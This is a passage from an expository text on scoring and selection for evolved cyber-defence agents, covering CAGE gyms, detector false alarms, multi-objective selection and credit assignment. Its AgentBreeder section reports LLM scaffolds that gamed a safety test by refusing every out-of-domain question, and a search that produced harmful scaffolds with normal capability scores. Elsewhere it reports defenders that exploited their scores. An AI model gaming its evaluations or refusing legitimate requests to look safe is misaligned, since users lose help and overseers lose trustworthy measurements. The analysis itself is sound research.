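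Different defences can also earn similar totals. Two of the three top-ranked agents relied on decoys, while the third mostly analysed machines and removed red before it gained root access. Over 100 steps, the decoy-heavy second agent lost about 11 points against B-line, an attacker that knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, and about 19 against Meander, which explores each part of the network in turn. The first agent lost about 14 against B-line and 17 against Meander. Operators might well prefer one style, perhaps because their staff would have to maintain the decoys, but they can't express that preference through the score.

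### CAGE Challenge 4: charging for what users lose

In CAGE Challenge 4 the network belongs to a military base that coordinates drones. TTCP divides it into four smaller networks connected through the internet:

- Deployed Networks A and B each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each of these four zones has its own blue agent.
- The headquarters network has a public access zone, an admin zone and an office network, and a fifth blue agent defends all three.
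- The contractor network controls the drones and has no defender. Red starts there, and blue can never remove it completely.

Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the simulator draws new numbers for each game. A green agent works on every machine. At most one red agent can operate in each zone, and a new one can get in through phishing or when a user connects to a compromised service. Some blue agents can send each other eight-bit messages.

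A game has 500 steps and three phases. In Phase 1, all missions have the same low priority. The mission in Network A takes priority in Phase 2A, and the mission in Network B takes priority in Phase 2B. The table shows how many points blue loses when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when a user reaches a compromised service or red deliberately disrupts one, in that order.

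| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

The rules deduct no points for restoring a machine, but a restore takes five steps, during which the machine's user cannot work. If the user tried to do local work at every step, one restore in Operational Zone A would lose the defender 5 points in Phase 1 and 50 in Phase 2A. The defender therefore has a reason to finish repairs before the mission starts.

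This removes Agent A's shortcut, because the failed requests that its restores cause now count against it. It also covers disruptive actions that the designer never listed. For example, a defender could keep red out by blocking all traffic between zones. A penalty for restores would not affect that defender, but the CAGE 4 rule penalises it whenever the block stops a user from reaching a service. Blue also loses points for failures that red causes, so it cannot raise its score by avoiding a repair that would save users more work than it disrupts.

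The rule still omits a good deal. CAGE 2 penalises blue for every step in which red has root access to a machine, but CAGE 4 doesn't penalise an intruder's presence on a user's machine until the intruder interferes with work, disrupts a service or compromises a service that somebody uses. The rule also leaves out confidentiality, since none of red's actions in the simulator steals data, and staff time, so restoring a machine carries no penalty if the user happens not to need it.

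Some of the weights are hard to explain. While Network A's mission is active, blue loses 1 point for each failed connection by a user in Restricted Zone B. While Network B's mission is active, it loses 3 points for the same failure in Restricted Zone A. The two networks have the same layout, and TTCP's rules give no reason for the difference. In the operational zone whose mission is active, blue loses 10 points when local work fails but nothing when a connection to a service fails.

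The final score also doesn't show what went wrong. In TTCP's (2024) sample output for testing a submission, placeholder agents average −18,386. That score could result from about 1,800 failures in an active operational zone, or from ten times as many minor failures elsewhere. An operator would need the separate counts to tell which.

In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues found that defenders trained on this score often chose to analyse a machine on which red already had root access, where an expert would expect a stronger response. The researchers judge that the learned policies fall short of good security practice. It is unclear how much of this the score caused, because the agents also scored below the best CAGE 4 entries and may have just needed better training.

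TTCP reserves the right to remove any agent that exploits a mechanism for an unfair advantage, and decides each case individually. So part of what the organisers want is left to human judgement rather than included in the score.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Evolved defenders often include a detector. Accuracy, the share of events the detector labels correctly, is the obvious score but works badly when attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events, of which 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless.

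Suppose 100 of every million events are attacks. A detector that never raises an alert is right about every harmless event, so its accuracy is 99.99%. Another detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks but raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless events, or 9,999 of them, so its accuracy is only 99%. If fitness is accuracy, the silent detector wins every tournament between the two.

The second detector has a serious problem of its own. It raises 10,098 alerts and only 99 are real, so it is right in about 1% of its alerts. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

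p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of events that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Raising d from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01% raises it to about half. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues for this reason that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance.

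A designer could test candidates on equal numbers of malicious and harmless events. The silent detector would then score 50% and the other detector 99%, so selection would favour the useful one. But operators could not tell from the 99% score that almost every alert on the real network will be false.

Separate penalties for missed attacks and false alarms reflect the operators' goal better. Across the million events, the silent detector misses 99 attacks that the useful detector catches, while the useful detector raises 9,999 false alarms. The useful detector therefore scores better only if the penalty for a missed attack is more than 101 times the penalty for a false alarm. Operators may well consider a missed attack that much worse if an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but perhaps not if each false alarm makes the defender restore a machine.

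*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the same point about responses. Acting on every signal is costly because most signals are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

Gyms make this problem look smaller than it is. Red has a foothold from the first step of every CAGE 2 game and is always nearby in CAGE 4. CAGE 4 makes about 1% of users' actions look suspicious, so its defenders get some false alerts, but they never defend a network that goes months without an attack.

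### Four ways to combine the aims

Even when a designer has a number for each aim, selection still needs a rule for which of two candidates is better. For example, Agent A has no compromised host-steps but fails 40% of requests, while Agent B has 30 compromised host-steps and fails 2%.

**A weighted sum** multiplies each aim by its importance and adds the results. If each percentage point of failed requests subtracts w from the score, A scores −40w and B scores −30 − 2w. B scores higher when w exceeds 30/38, or about 0.79.

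With this weight, one more failed request in every hundred is as bad as leaving a machine in the attacker's hands for 0.79 of a simulated step. It is not obvious who could justify that number. A service manager may know how much harm failed requests do, and a security analyst may have a view on intrusions, but setting the weight requires both, as well as an idea of how long a step lasts in real time. Kiely and colleagues present the CAGE 2 weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 without deriving them.

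The right weight also depends on how the designer measures each aim. If the game lasted twice as long and both agents behaved as before, B would have 60 host-steps but would still fail 2% of requests. The threshold would double to 1.58. With a weight of 1, selection would therefore favour B in the short game and A in the long one.

Operators find it easier to compare two outcomes than to name a weight, but each comparison narrows the range of possible weights only a little. Preferring B to A shows only that w is above 0.79. Suppose evolution then produces Agent C, with 10 host-steps and 20% of requests failing. At w = 0.8, C scores better than both A and B. If the operators also prefer B to C, w must be above 1.11. Each new kind of defender may require another comparison.

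Wilkerson and Tauritz warn that even with good weights, candidates can raise some fitness components in ways that harm the whole.

**A hard constraint** is a limit that rules out every candidate that breaks it. If no defender may fail more than 5% of requests, A and C are rejected and B wins. Operators may find a limit easier to state than a weight, since many organisations already promise their users a certain level of service.

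A limit is a yes-or-no requirement, so when the whole population breaks it, it doesn't separate candidates that nearly meet it from those that are far off. One remedy is to rank the candidates that break the limit by how far they exceed it, and to place them all below any candidate that meets it. A limit also doesn't reward candidates for doing better than it requires. If failing 4.9% of requests saves a single host-step, evolution will tend towards 4.9%.

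Constraints suit the last aim in the table, which is to limit what an agent may do without asking. If a defender must never shut down a particular machine, the designer can leave that action out of the encoding, and selection cannot bring it back. This works only for actions that are always wrong. An instruction such as "Do not isolate the payroll server on payday without asking" needs a rule that checks the date and a way for the agent to ask.

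**Ranked priorities** compare candidates on the most important aim first and use the next aim only to break ties. If compromises come first, A still beats B, but among the variants of A that all had 0 host-steps, the one that failed the fewest requests would now win. If service comes first, B beats A, but a defender that failed 1.9% of requests and let the attacker take half the network would beat B. Exact ties are rare when the first measure is fine-grained, so later priorities often have no effect. A designer can create more ties by rounding, for example by treating results within the same band of 50 host-steps as equal.

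TTCP describes blue's task in CAGE 4 as a list of priorities, starting with critical infrastructure and continuing with enterprise servers "where possible". The scoring turns this list into a weighted sum, so eleven minor failures at headquarters outweigh one failure of critical work in an active operational zone, which could not happen under a strict ranking.

**Pareto selection** avoids choosing weights before the search. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and the algorithm selects parents from it. A, B and C are all on the front because any gain in security among them comes with some loss of service. At the end of the search, the operators see the whole front and choose a candidate from it.

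The method can also keep compromises that a weighted sum would discard. If C had 18 host-steps instead of 10, it would beat A only with a weight above 0.9 and B only with a weight below about 0.67, so no weight would make it the winner. Yet neither A nor B would dominate it, and an operator might well prefer it to both.

The method has two weaknesses here. First, it keeps extreme candidates. Agent A remains on the front until another defender reaches 0 host-steps with fewer failed requests. Second, it becomes less able to separate candidates as the number of aims grows. If two candidates' results are independent and never tie, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two aims, but only about 3% with all six aims in the table. Almost every candidate would then be on the front, and selection would have little basis for choosing between them.

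### AgentBreeder: a search for capability and safety

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used Pareto selection to evolve AI systems for capability and safety at the same time. The candidates are scaffolds, programs that make several language models (or several copies of one) work together on a question. Although these systems don't defend networks, the problem has the same structure, with one score for doing the job and another for avoiding harm.

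The search started from seven hand-designed scaffolds and ran for 20 generations of ten new scaffolds each. A language model wrote the new scaffolds by altering a parent's code or combining two parents. The program grouped scaffolds with similar code and chose parents from the Pareto front of each group, which kept the designs varied.

Rosser and Foerster ran the search separately for each of three capability tests: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). They measured safety by responses to harmful prompts. The table gives held-out results, in per cent, for the scaffold they selected from each run.

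| Run | Capability: best starting scaffold | Capability: selected | Safety: selected | Helpfulness: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The starting scaffolds scored between 85 and 87 on helpfulness, and the safest of them scored 40.8 on safety. Rosser and Foerster report that safety improved by 79.4% on average, with capability maintained or improved. The safety gain is large in two of the three runs. The capability claim does not hold for the DROP run, where the selected scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting one, well outside the margins of error. Another scaffold from that run scored 79.0 on DROP, but only 46.4 on safety.

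The final choice was the scaffold with the highest sum of capability and safety, excluding any that had gamed the safety test. A sum gives both aims equal weight. Pareto selection had avoided the need to weight them during the search, but picking a single winner required it. In the DROP run, equal weighting meant giving up 17 points of capability for about 40 points of safety.

Rosser and Foerster also argue that searching for both aims finds more capable scaffolds than searching for capability alone, but their results are mixed. The two-aim search reached 79.0 on DROP, compared with 72.3 for the capability-only search. On GPQA, the capability-only search did slightly better, with 41.2 against 39.2.

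A further experiment reversed the safety score, so that harmful answers earned points. After only ten generations, one scaffold scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the most harmful starting scaffold. It still scored 67.7 on DROP, about the same as several of the starting scaffolds, so a user who tested only its reading comprehension would not have detected the harm.

The GPQA run also produced the scaffold with the highest safety score, 95.2. Rosser and Foerster found that such scaffolds could earn high safety scores by apologising and refusing to help with any question outside their domain. These refusals did not lower the capability score, because the science questions were inside the domain. The scaffold scored 31.2 on GPQA, about the same as the starting scaffolds, but only 49.6 on helpfulness.

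It is the counterpart of Agent A and is safe because it refuses users' requests. Pareto selection did not remove it because neither of the two objectives measured refusals. The helpfulness test exposed it, but Rosser and Foerster ran that test only after the search, too late to affect selection.

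## Dividing a collective result among the agents

AgentBreeder gave each scaffold one score, although several language models worked inside it. A network can also have several defenders, like the five blue agents in CAGE Challenge 4, while operators care about the network as a whole. The team's result is the only score needed if evolution copies whole teams. But if it copies agents separately, the designer has to score each agent by deciding how much of the team's result to credit to it, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

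The obvious method is to score each agent on its own part of the network. In an invented example, one agent guards the office machines and another guards the servers, and each loses a point per time step for every compromised host in its zone. If the office agent hunts down an intruder, it loses 10 points before the intruder is removed. If it opens the route to the servers instead, it loses only 4 points before the intruder moves on, but the server agent then loses 30. Selection on individual scores therefore favours opening the route, although this worsens the network's total from −10 to −34.

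Agents can pass work to their neighbours as well as divert attackers to them. If each agent loses points only for the repairs it makes itself, it gains by leaving an infected machine for a neighbour to repair.

### Defending each machine and defending the system

*Principles of Security* (Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2013), a report written in 2008 for a US Navy strategy group, argues that the internet as a whole has this fault. Its routers deliver any valid message without examining the contents, so an attacker anywhere can reach any machine directly, and each machine has to defend itself. The attacker takes over the weakest machines and uses them against the rest. Stacey and Bar-Yam compare this to a country with no police or army, where every household buys its own guns.

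They propose that routers could refuse messages because of their content or origin, or that security software could spread from machine to machine by itself, as malware does. They acknowledge that the first remedy would restrict what people can send and that the second would take some control away from computer owners.

The argument fits the public internet better than a single organisation's network, whose operators can already filter traffic between zones. But it still matters for scoring, because an agent that loses points only for attacks on its own machines gains nothing by filtering an attack headed for another agent's.

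Stacey and Bar-Yam model collective defence on the immune system, which itself uses evolution. When a B cell (a type of white blood cell) detects an invader, it carries a piece of the invader to a lymph node and multiplies there, with a high rate of mutation. Offspring that bind poorly to the piece die, and the best binders enter the blood. The body therefore selects individual cells by a very narrow score, how well they bind, and the result usually serves the body as a whole.

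That seems to work because other mechanisms limit the harm a good binder can do. Before B cells mature, the body exposes them to its own molecules, and those that react either die or change their receptors. A B cell also usually needs a second signal from a helper T cell before it can multiply, according to *BASIS*, a proposal by Skormin, Delgado-Frias and colleagues for a network defence modelled on the immune system. They add that more than 90% of developing T cells fail the body's tests and never leave the thymus. A designer could copy this by giving a detector a simple individual score and requiring another agent's confirmation before anyone isolates a machine.

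These safeguards sometimes fail. In auto-immune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Stacey and Bar-Yam suggest that insulin-producing cells are common victims because there are few of them, so the immune system may not encounter them often enough to learn that they belong to the body. Defence agents could attack a payroll server for the same reason if it appears in only a handful of training games. Stacey and Bar-Yam also compare auto-immune damage to friendly fire in war and to security software that locks out legitimate users.

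On evolution in general, they write that selection can instil a purpose if people choose criteria that serve it, and that the method suits goals that are easy to specify but hard to reach, such as binding to a molecule. Network defence is not a goal of this kind. They base their argument on biology and the structure of the internet, not on experiments with defence agents.

### Shared scores and idle members

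If both agents in the invented case receive the network's total, the office agent no longer gains by sending the intruder to the servers. But an agent that does nothing gets the same score as a teammate that does all the defending, so selection can't favour either one within a team.

An agent can even score higher by staying idle. Suppose a repair earns a team of five agents 5 points, split equally, and the agent that makes it loses 2 points because its own users have to wait. That agent ends up 1 point worse off, each of its four teammates gains 1, and the team gains 3 overall. If the program selects agents by their individual totals and mixes them into new teams at random, idle agents will spread, even though each repair they skip deprives the team of 3 points.

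A shared score is also a weak measure of any one agent's contribution. If the agents contribute independently to the team's result, with equal variation, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the result is 1 divided by the square root of the number of agents. This is about 0.45 in a team of five and 0.12 in a team of 70. With tournaments of two, an agent's contribution would rise by about 0.25 standard deviations per generation in the smaller team and 0.07 in the larger one, compared with 0.56 if each agent had an exact individual score.

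Another option is to select whole teams. *The cancellation effect at the group level* explains that defectors do better than cooperators within a group, but groups with more cooperators do better than groups with fewer. Selecting teams makes use of this difference between groups. Animal breeders have tested how much this helps.

### Muir's hens

Hens in a shared cage peck and sometimes kill one another. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that the most productive hens are also the most aggressive, so a farmer who breeds from them can end up with fewer eggs.

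Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes an experiment that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed the offspring of each father together, and selected or rejected each family as a group. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, each cage held nine birds. The results changed quickly:

| Measure, over a year | Before | After |
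|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The mortality figures are for the second and sixth generations, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third. Much of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, longer survival alone would have raised output to about 180 eggs.

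Muir kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages, where 9.1% of the hens died. By the sixth generation, the selected hens survived in shared cages about as well as the unselected hens survived alone. That comparison doesn't show that group selection beats individual selection. As evidence for that, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, cite work that started both methods from the same base population. In that work, individual selection reduced survival and produced hens that laid fewer eggs and pecked each other more.

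The original experiment also combined two changes, because Muir selected groups and made each group a family. The 2013 quail experiment isolates the effect of housing relatives together. Muir and colleagues selected two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to estimate each bird's genetic merit. Each cage held 16 birds, and a bird that died counted as weighing nothing. The birds in a cage all had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other.

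Weight rose by 1.30 grams per hatch in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, which was indistinguishable from zero. Mortality in the later hatches was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages. The breeders selected for the same trait in both groups, but when relatives share a cage, a family of aggressive birds harms its own members, and this lowers the whole family's estimated merit.

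In the paper's genetic estimates, the variance in birds' effects on their own weight was 24.6, and the covariance between that effect and a bird's effect on each cage mate was −1.2. Over 15 cage mates, the covariance adds up to −18. So if a breeder selects unrelated birds on their own weight, the harm to their cage mates cancels almost three quarters of the gain.

Breeders can also estimate each bird's effect on its cage mates and include it in the score. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises a companion experiment that used this method on quail. Weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch, while selection that ignored effects on others did not increase weight and led to more deaths. Including these effects in the score worked, but less well than housing relatives together. Muir and colleagues note that the effects can be hard to estimate reliably.

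Kinship determines who benefits from helpful behaviour. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if r·b > c, where c is the helper's loss, b is the others' gain and r is their relatedness to the helper. In the repair example, the helper loses 1 point and the others gain 4 between them, so repairs spread if r is above 1/4. The value of r is 0 in randomly mixed teams and 1 in a team of identical copies.

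Selecting whole families increases inbreeding because fewer families contribute to the next generation. Evolved defenders lose variety in a similar way. If 1,000 simulated agents work in teams of ten identical copies, the program tests only 100 different designs.

### Teams of simulated robots

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested the same choices in software. Ten small simulated robots searched a 50-by-50 centimetre arena for tokens and pushed them to one wall. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large token took at least two robots.

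Each team had either ten identical robots or ten different ones, and the program selected either individuals or teams, which made four combinations. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, with 20 separate runs for every combination and task. Waibel and colleagues then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times.

When all the tokens were small and each robot earned a point for every token it delivered, mixed teams under individual selection did best. Their lead seems to have come from being able to try more designs, since it disappeared when Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of designs and tests.

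With only large tokens, every member of the team earned a point for each delivery, whether or not it had helped. Teams of copies now did best, by up to 70%. This shared credit was part of the reason. When only the two carriers earned points, and the number of designs and tests was again equal, individual selection worked better than team selection for mixed teams, but mixed teams still did not catch up with the copies. Waibel and colleagues suggest this is because a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

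The third task had both kinds of token. A large token was worth 10 points to the team, 1 for each member, while a small token earned 1 point for its carrier alone. A robot could therefore collect small tokens for itself and still share in the points from every large token its teammates moved. Mixed teams under individual selection collected most of the small tokens but few of the large ones. The other three combinations collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones.

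Waibel and colleagues then changed the credit rule during a run. For the first 300 generations, each of the two robots that carried a large token earned 5 points, and the mixed teams learned to favour large tokens. After that, every team member earned 1 point for each large token instead. The team still earned 10 points per large token, but the change in who received them led the robots to favour small tokens by generation 500, and the team's total fell significantly.

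Selecting whole teams did not help much when their members differed. This combination did worst of all in the small-token task, because good robots could be on bad teams and vice versa. When team members were copies of one another, selecting teams rather than individuals made no significant difference.

Waibel and colleagues therefore call identical copies a safe choice when nobody knows how much cooperation a task needs, provided the task does not reward specialisation. They didn't test tasks that reward it, and network defence may be one, since guarding a gateway differs from guarding a database. Identical copies can still behave differently, though, because a single program could contain separate rules for gateways and databases and apply whichever fits its position.

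### Difference evaluation

If designers want to evolve specialists separately, they need a better individual score. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask how to derive each agent's private score from a score for the whole system, so that agents that pursue their own scores also improve the whole. One answer is difference evaluation, which gives agent i the credit

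Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

where G is the team's result. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls one version the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the actual result with one in which the agent "had never existed". A designer can also replace the agent with some fixed default behaviour instead of removing it.

The agent's behaviour affects only the first term, so if it changes its behaviour while its teammates keep theirs, its credit and the team's result rise or fall by the same amount. In the invented case at the start of this section, the office agent would lose 24 points of credit by opening the route to the servers, as many as the network loses. Subtracting the second term also removes much of the variation that the teammates cause, which makes the signal clearer than a shared score.

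The alignment is only with G, the team's score, so any flaw in G carries over to the agents' individual scores. If G counts only compromised host-steps, a team member that behaves like Agent A still receives full credit.

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer compared an individual score, a shared score and difference evaluation on simulated planetary rovers. The rovers moved around a square to observe points of interest, and only the closest observation of each point counted towards the team's result. Each rover had its own evolving population of ten neural networks, so a network competed only with the others in its population.

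Under the individual score, rovers crowded around the same valuable points and neglected the rest. Under the shared score, a rover could hardly detect its own effect among those of the others. Difference evaluation gave a rover credit for a point only when it was the closest rover, and only for its improvement over the second-closest. This method produced the best results with 30 rovers, and its lead grew as the teams approached 70. With only five rovers, in a test where the surroundings kept changing, the individual score did as well as the shared one because the rovers rarely interfered with each other. The paper reports an advantage of up to 400% over the shared score, but that figure compares how much each method improved on rovers that move at random, so it does not mean that the team collected five times as much.

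Calculating the difference normally requires knowledge of the whole system, so Colby, Curran and colleagues look for estimates that need less knowledge in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Knowledge*. In a square 75 units wide, the rovers did almost as well when they could detect other rovers only within 4 units, and performance fell only when the radius shrank to 2.

For the rovers, a formula gives the result the team would have had without one member. A cyber gym has no such formula, because an attacker that meets no agent at the gateway will take a different path. The evaluator has to play the game again without that agent. If the two games are independent, the difference between their results has twice the variance of a single result. Using the same random numbers in both games reduces this noise until the games diverge.

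### When two agents back each other up

Difference evaluation can also undervalue agents that duplicate each other's work. Suppose a network's value is 1, plus 6 if the gateway agent works, plus 3 if at least one of two server agents works. With all three agents working, the value is 10. Removing the gateway agent lowers it to 4, so that agent's credit is 6. Removing only one server agent leaves it at 10, so each server agent's credit is 0.

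A program that discards agents with no credit would remove both server agents, and the value would fall to 7. The alignment guarantee doesn't cover this because it applies only when one agent changes at a time. If the program removed one server agent and then recalculated, the other would have a credit of 3 and survive.

Separate populations for each role reduce the problem but do not remove it. While one server agent works, a working candidate and a broken candidate for the other position both score 0, so which one spreads is a matter of chance. If both positions acquire broken agents in the same generation, the network loses 3 points before selection can take effect. A related difficulty is that an agent's fitness depends on the collaborators it happens to have. Colby and Tumer address this by combining difference evaluation with a "hall of fame" that approximates the best collaborators.

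The formula for the network's value also gives no weight to having a spare server agent. Operators who want one can include failures in the test. If each server agent is independently out of action in 10% of games, a working agent earns 3 points of credit when it is running and the other is not. It then averages 0.27 points per game, which at least distinguishes it from a broken agent.

The Shapley value, from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games, instead splits the credit for duplicated work. An agent's share is the increase in the team's value when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. The gateway agent always adds 6. A server agent adds 3 if it joins before the other and 0 if it joins after, so it averages 1.5.

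| Agent | Difference evaluation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 6 | 6 |
| First server agent | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second server agent | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6 | 9 |

The Shapley values add up to 9, the total that the three agents add to the network's starting value of 1. Both server agents now receive some of the credit.

But selection on Shapley credit can reject a change that helps the team. Suppose a new gateway agent relies on reports from both server agents. It adds 7 points when both are present and nothing otherwise, and the full team's value rises from 10 to 11. The gateway agent's difference evaluation rises from 6 to 7, but its Shapley value falls to about 2.3, because it adds those 7 points only in the third of orders where it joins last. Operators who expect agents to fail might still prefer the old gateway agent, but if the whole team will always be running, the new one is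 better and Shapley credit favours the old one.

The two methods also differ greatly in how many results they need. For a team of n agents, difference evaluation needs n + 1 results, one for the full team and one for the team without each member in turn. An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every possible subset of the team, or 2ⁿ results. For five agents, difference evaluation needs 6 results and the Shapley calculation needs 32. For twenty agents, they need 21 and 1,048,576.

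The smallest run that Hemberg and colleagues describe takes about 400 games. If every candidate were a team of five, selecting whole teams would still take 400 games, while difference evaluation would take 2,400 and exact Shapley values 12,800. A designer can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders. With 100 orders, the estimate for each server agent would typically be off by about 0.15, which is small enough to tell 1.5 from 0. For a team of twenty, though, 100 orders would still require up to about 1,900 games for every team the program scores.

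## What the simulator counts and what it misses

Every method of dividing credit starts from the team's result, which the evaluator computes from a simulated network. No scoring rule can penalise an event that the simulator does not record. One reason events go unrecorded is the order in which the agents take turns.

### Compromises that vanish within a step

In most gyms, red and blue each act once per step in a fixed order, and the program then computes the score from the resulting state of the network. Suppose red moves first and takes over a machine, and blue restores it in the same step. The machine is clean when the program computes the score, so the score is the same as if the attack had never happened.

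Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, propose a ground-truth score that also looks at the network between the two moves:

Score(t) = max(m_mid, m_end)

Here m_mid is the number of compromised machines partway through step t, after one agent has moved, and m_end is the number at the end of the step. Lower values are better. In the worked example, three machines are compromised after red's move, and blue's restore reduces that to two. The usual count is 2, but the ground-truth score is max(3, 2) = 3.

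A score measured only at the end of each step can miss every successful attack. In one of their test games, red attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. A defender that restores the attacked machine every time ends each step with a clean network, so a score that awards 1 point per clean step gives it 100 out of 100. Its ground-truth score averages 0.9, because red holds a machine at some point in 90% of steps.

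One weakness of the ground-truth score is that it counts a machine that red holds for a moment as much as one that red holds for the whole step. Whether that is too harsh depends on how long a step would last on a real network. An intruder with one second on a server may achieve little, but ten minutes is long enough to copy a password file. The score also relies on information available only in a simulator, so Bates and colleagues offer it for training and evaluation, not for use on a live network.

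It isn't clear how much CAGE Challenge 2 hides in this way, because sources disagree about which side moves first. Bates and colleagues write that red does. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), who recorded the true state of every machine before each blue move, write in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* that blue does. If blue moves first, red's latest gains are still there at the end of the step, and the usual count misses nothing.

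### Five scores compared

Defenders trained on different scores normally have no common scale, so Bates and colleagues used the ground-truth score to compare five designs. They trained all the defenders by reinforcement learning, mainly with PPO.

Their simpler gym was Yawning Titan, set up as a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. Red enters at a fixed machine and spreads along the chain. Blue can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. In one version red moves first in every step, in another blue does, and in a third the order alternates, so red sometimes moves twice before blue can respond. For each combination of score, size and order, the researchers trained 25 defenders from scratch and tested each in 1,000 games of 100 steps.

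The table shows the average number of compromised machines by the ground-truth score, first across all sizes and orders and then for the 50-machine network alone.

| Score used in training | Points per step | All games | 50 machines, red first | 50 machines, blue first | 50 machines, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
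| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Complex dense | −1 per compromised machine, and penalties for actions | 6.21 | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

(The paper's breakdown by size gives the complex dense score an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five, which is impossible. The overall figure of 6.21 implies about 1.65, so the error is probably in the breakdown.)

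The two scores that reward a clean network did best, and most of their lead comes from the larger networks. With 50 machines and red moving first, all 25 defenders trained on each of them reached 0.90, the best possible result, while none of the densely scored defenders did. When the order alternated, no score worked reliably at that size, although the best defender from each of the two leading designs got down to 0.94.

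The sparse negative score failed because it penalises only total defeat. A defender that keeps one machine clean loses no points, however many others it gives up. In the games where red moved first, these defenders averaged a perfect 0.0 on their own score and 9.3 compromised machines. Bates and colleagues point out that the signal fades as the defender improves, because total defeats become rare and there is less to learn from. Under evolution, defenders that had reached 0.0 would tie, like the variants of Agent A with no compromised host-steps.

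The winners also resemble Agent A. When red moved first, defenders trained on the two leading scores restored a machine in all 100 steps, while those trained on the complex dense score, which deducts half a point for each restore, did so in about 81. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse scores can lead to sparing use of costly actions without any explicit penalty. That holds for the sparse positive score when the order alternates, with 59 restores against 81, but not when red moves first. This version of Yawning Titan has no simulated users, and the ground-truth score doesn't count restores, so neither measures the disruption that restores cause.

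### A mixed result in the more realistic gym

Bates and colleagues repeated the experiment in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the CAGE Challenge 2 game, with 13 machines and the B-line attacker. They adapted the sparse scores to this game. The sparse positive score rewards the defender when no machine is compromised and the attacker is still among the user machines, and the sparse negative score penalises disruption of the operational server. The table compares defenders trained on the sparse positive score with those trained on the challenge's own dense score.

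| Measure | Sparse positive | CAGE 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth score, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Ground-truth score, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Privilege escalations per game, user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Privilege escalations per game, enterprise machines | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privilege escalations per game, operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per game | 0.28 | 0.03 |
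| Restores per game | 66 | 86 |

The sparse score has a small advantage on average, but the two scores differ more in which machines red reaches. Under the sparse score, red mostly gains full control of user machines and seldom of servers. However, red disrupts the operational server in about one game in four, compared with one in 33 under the dense score, and the sparse score's worst results are worse.

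An operator whose factory stops when the operational server stops might well choose the densely trained defender. Bates and colleagues suggest that this defender may have few disruptions because it gives up enterprise machines to keep red stuck near its target, a strategy they consider untenable on a real network. The ground-truth score can't show whether that trade is worthwhile, because it weights a laptop and the operational server equally.

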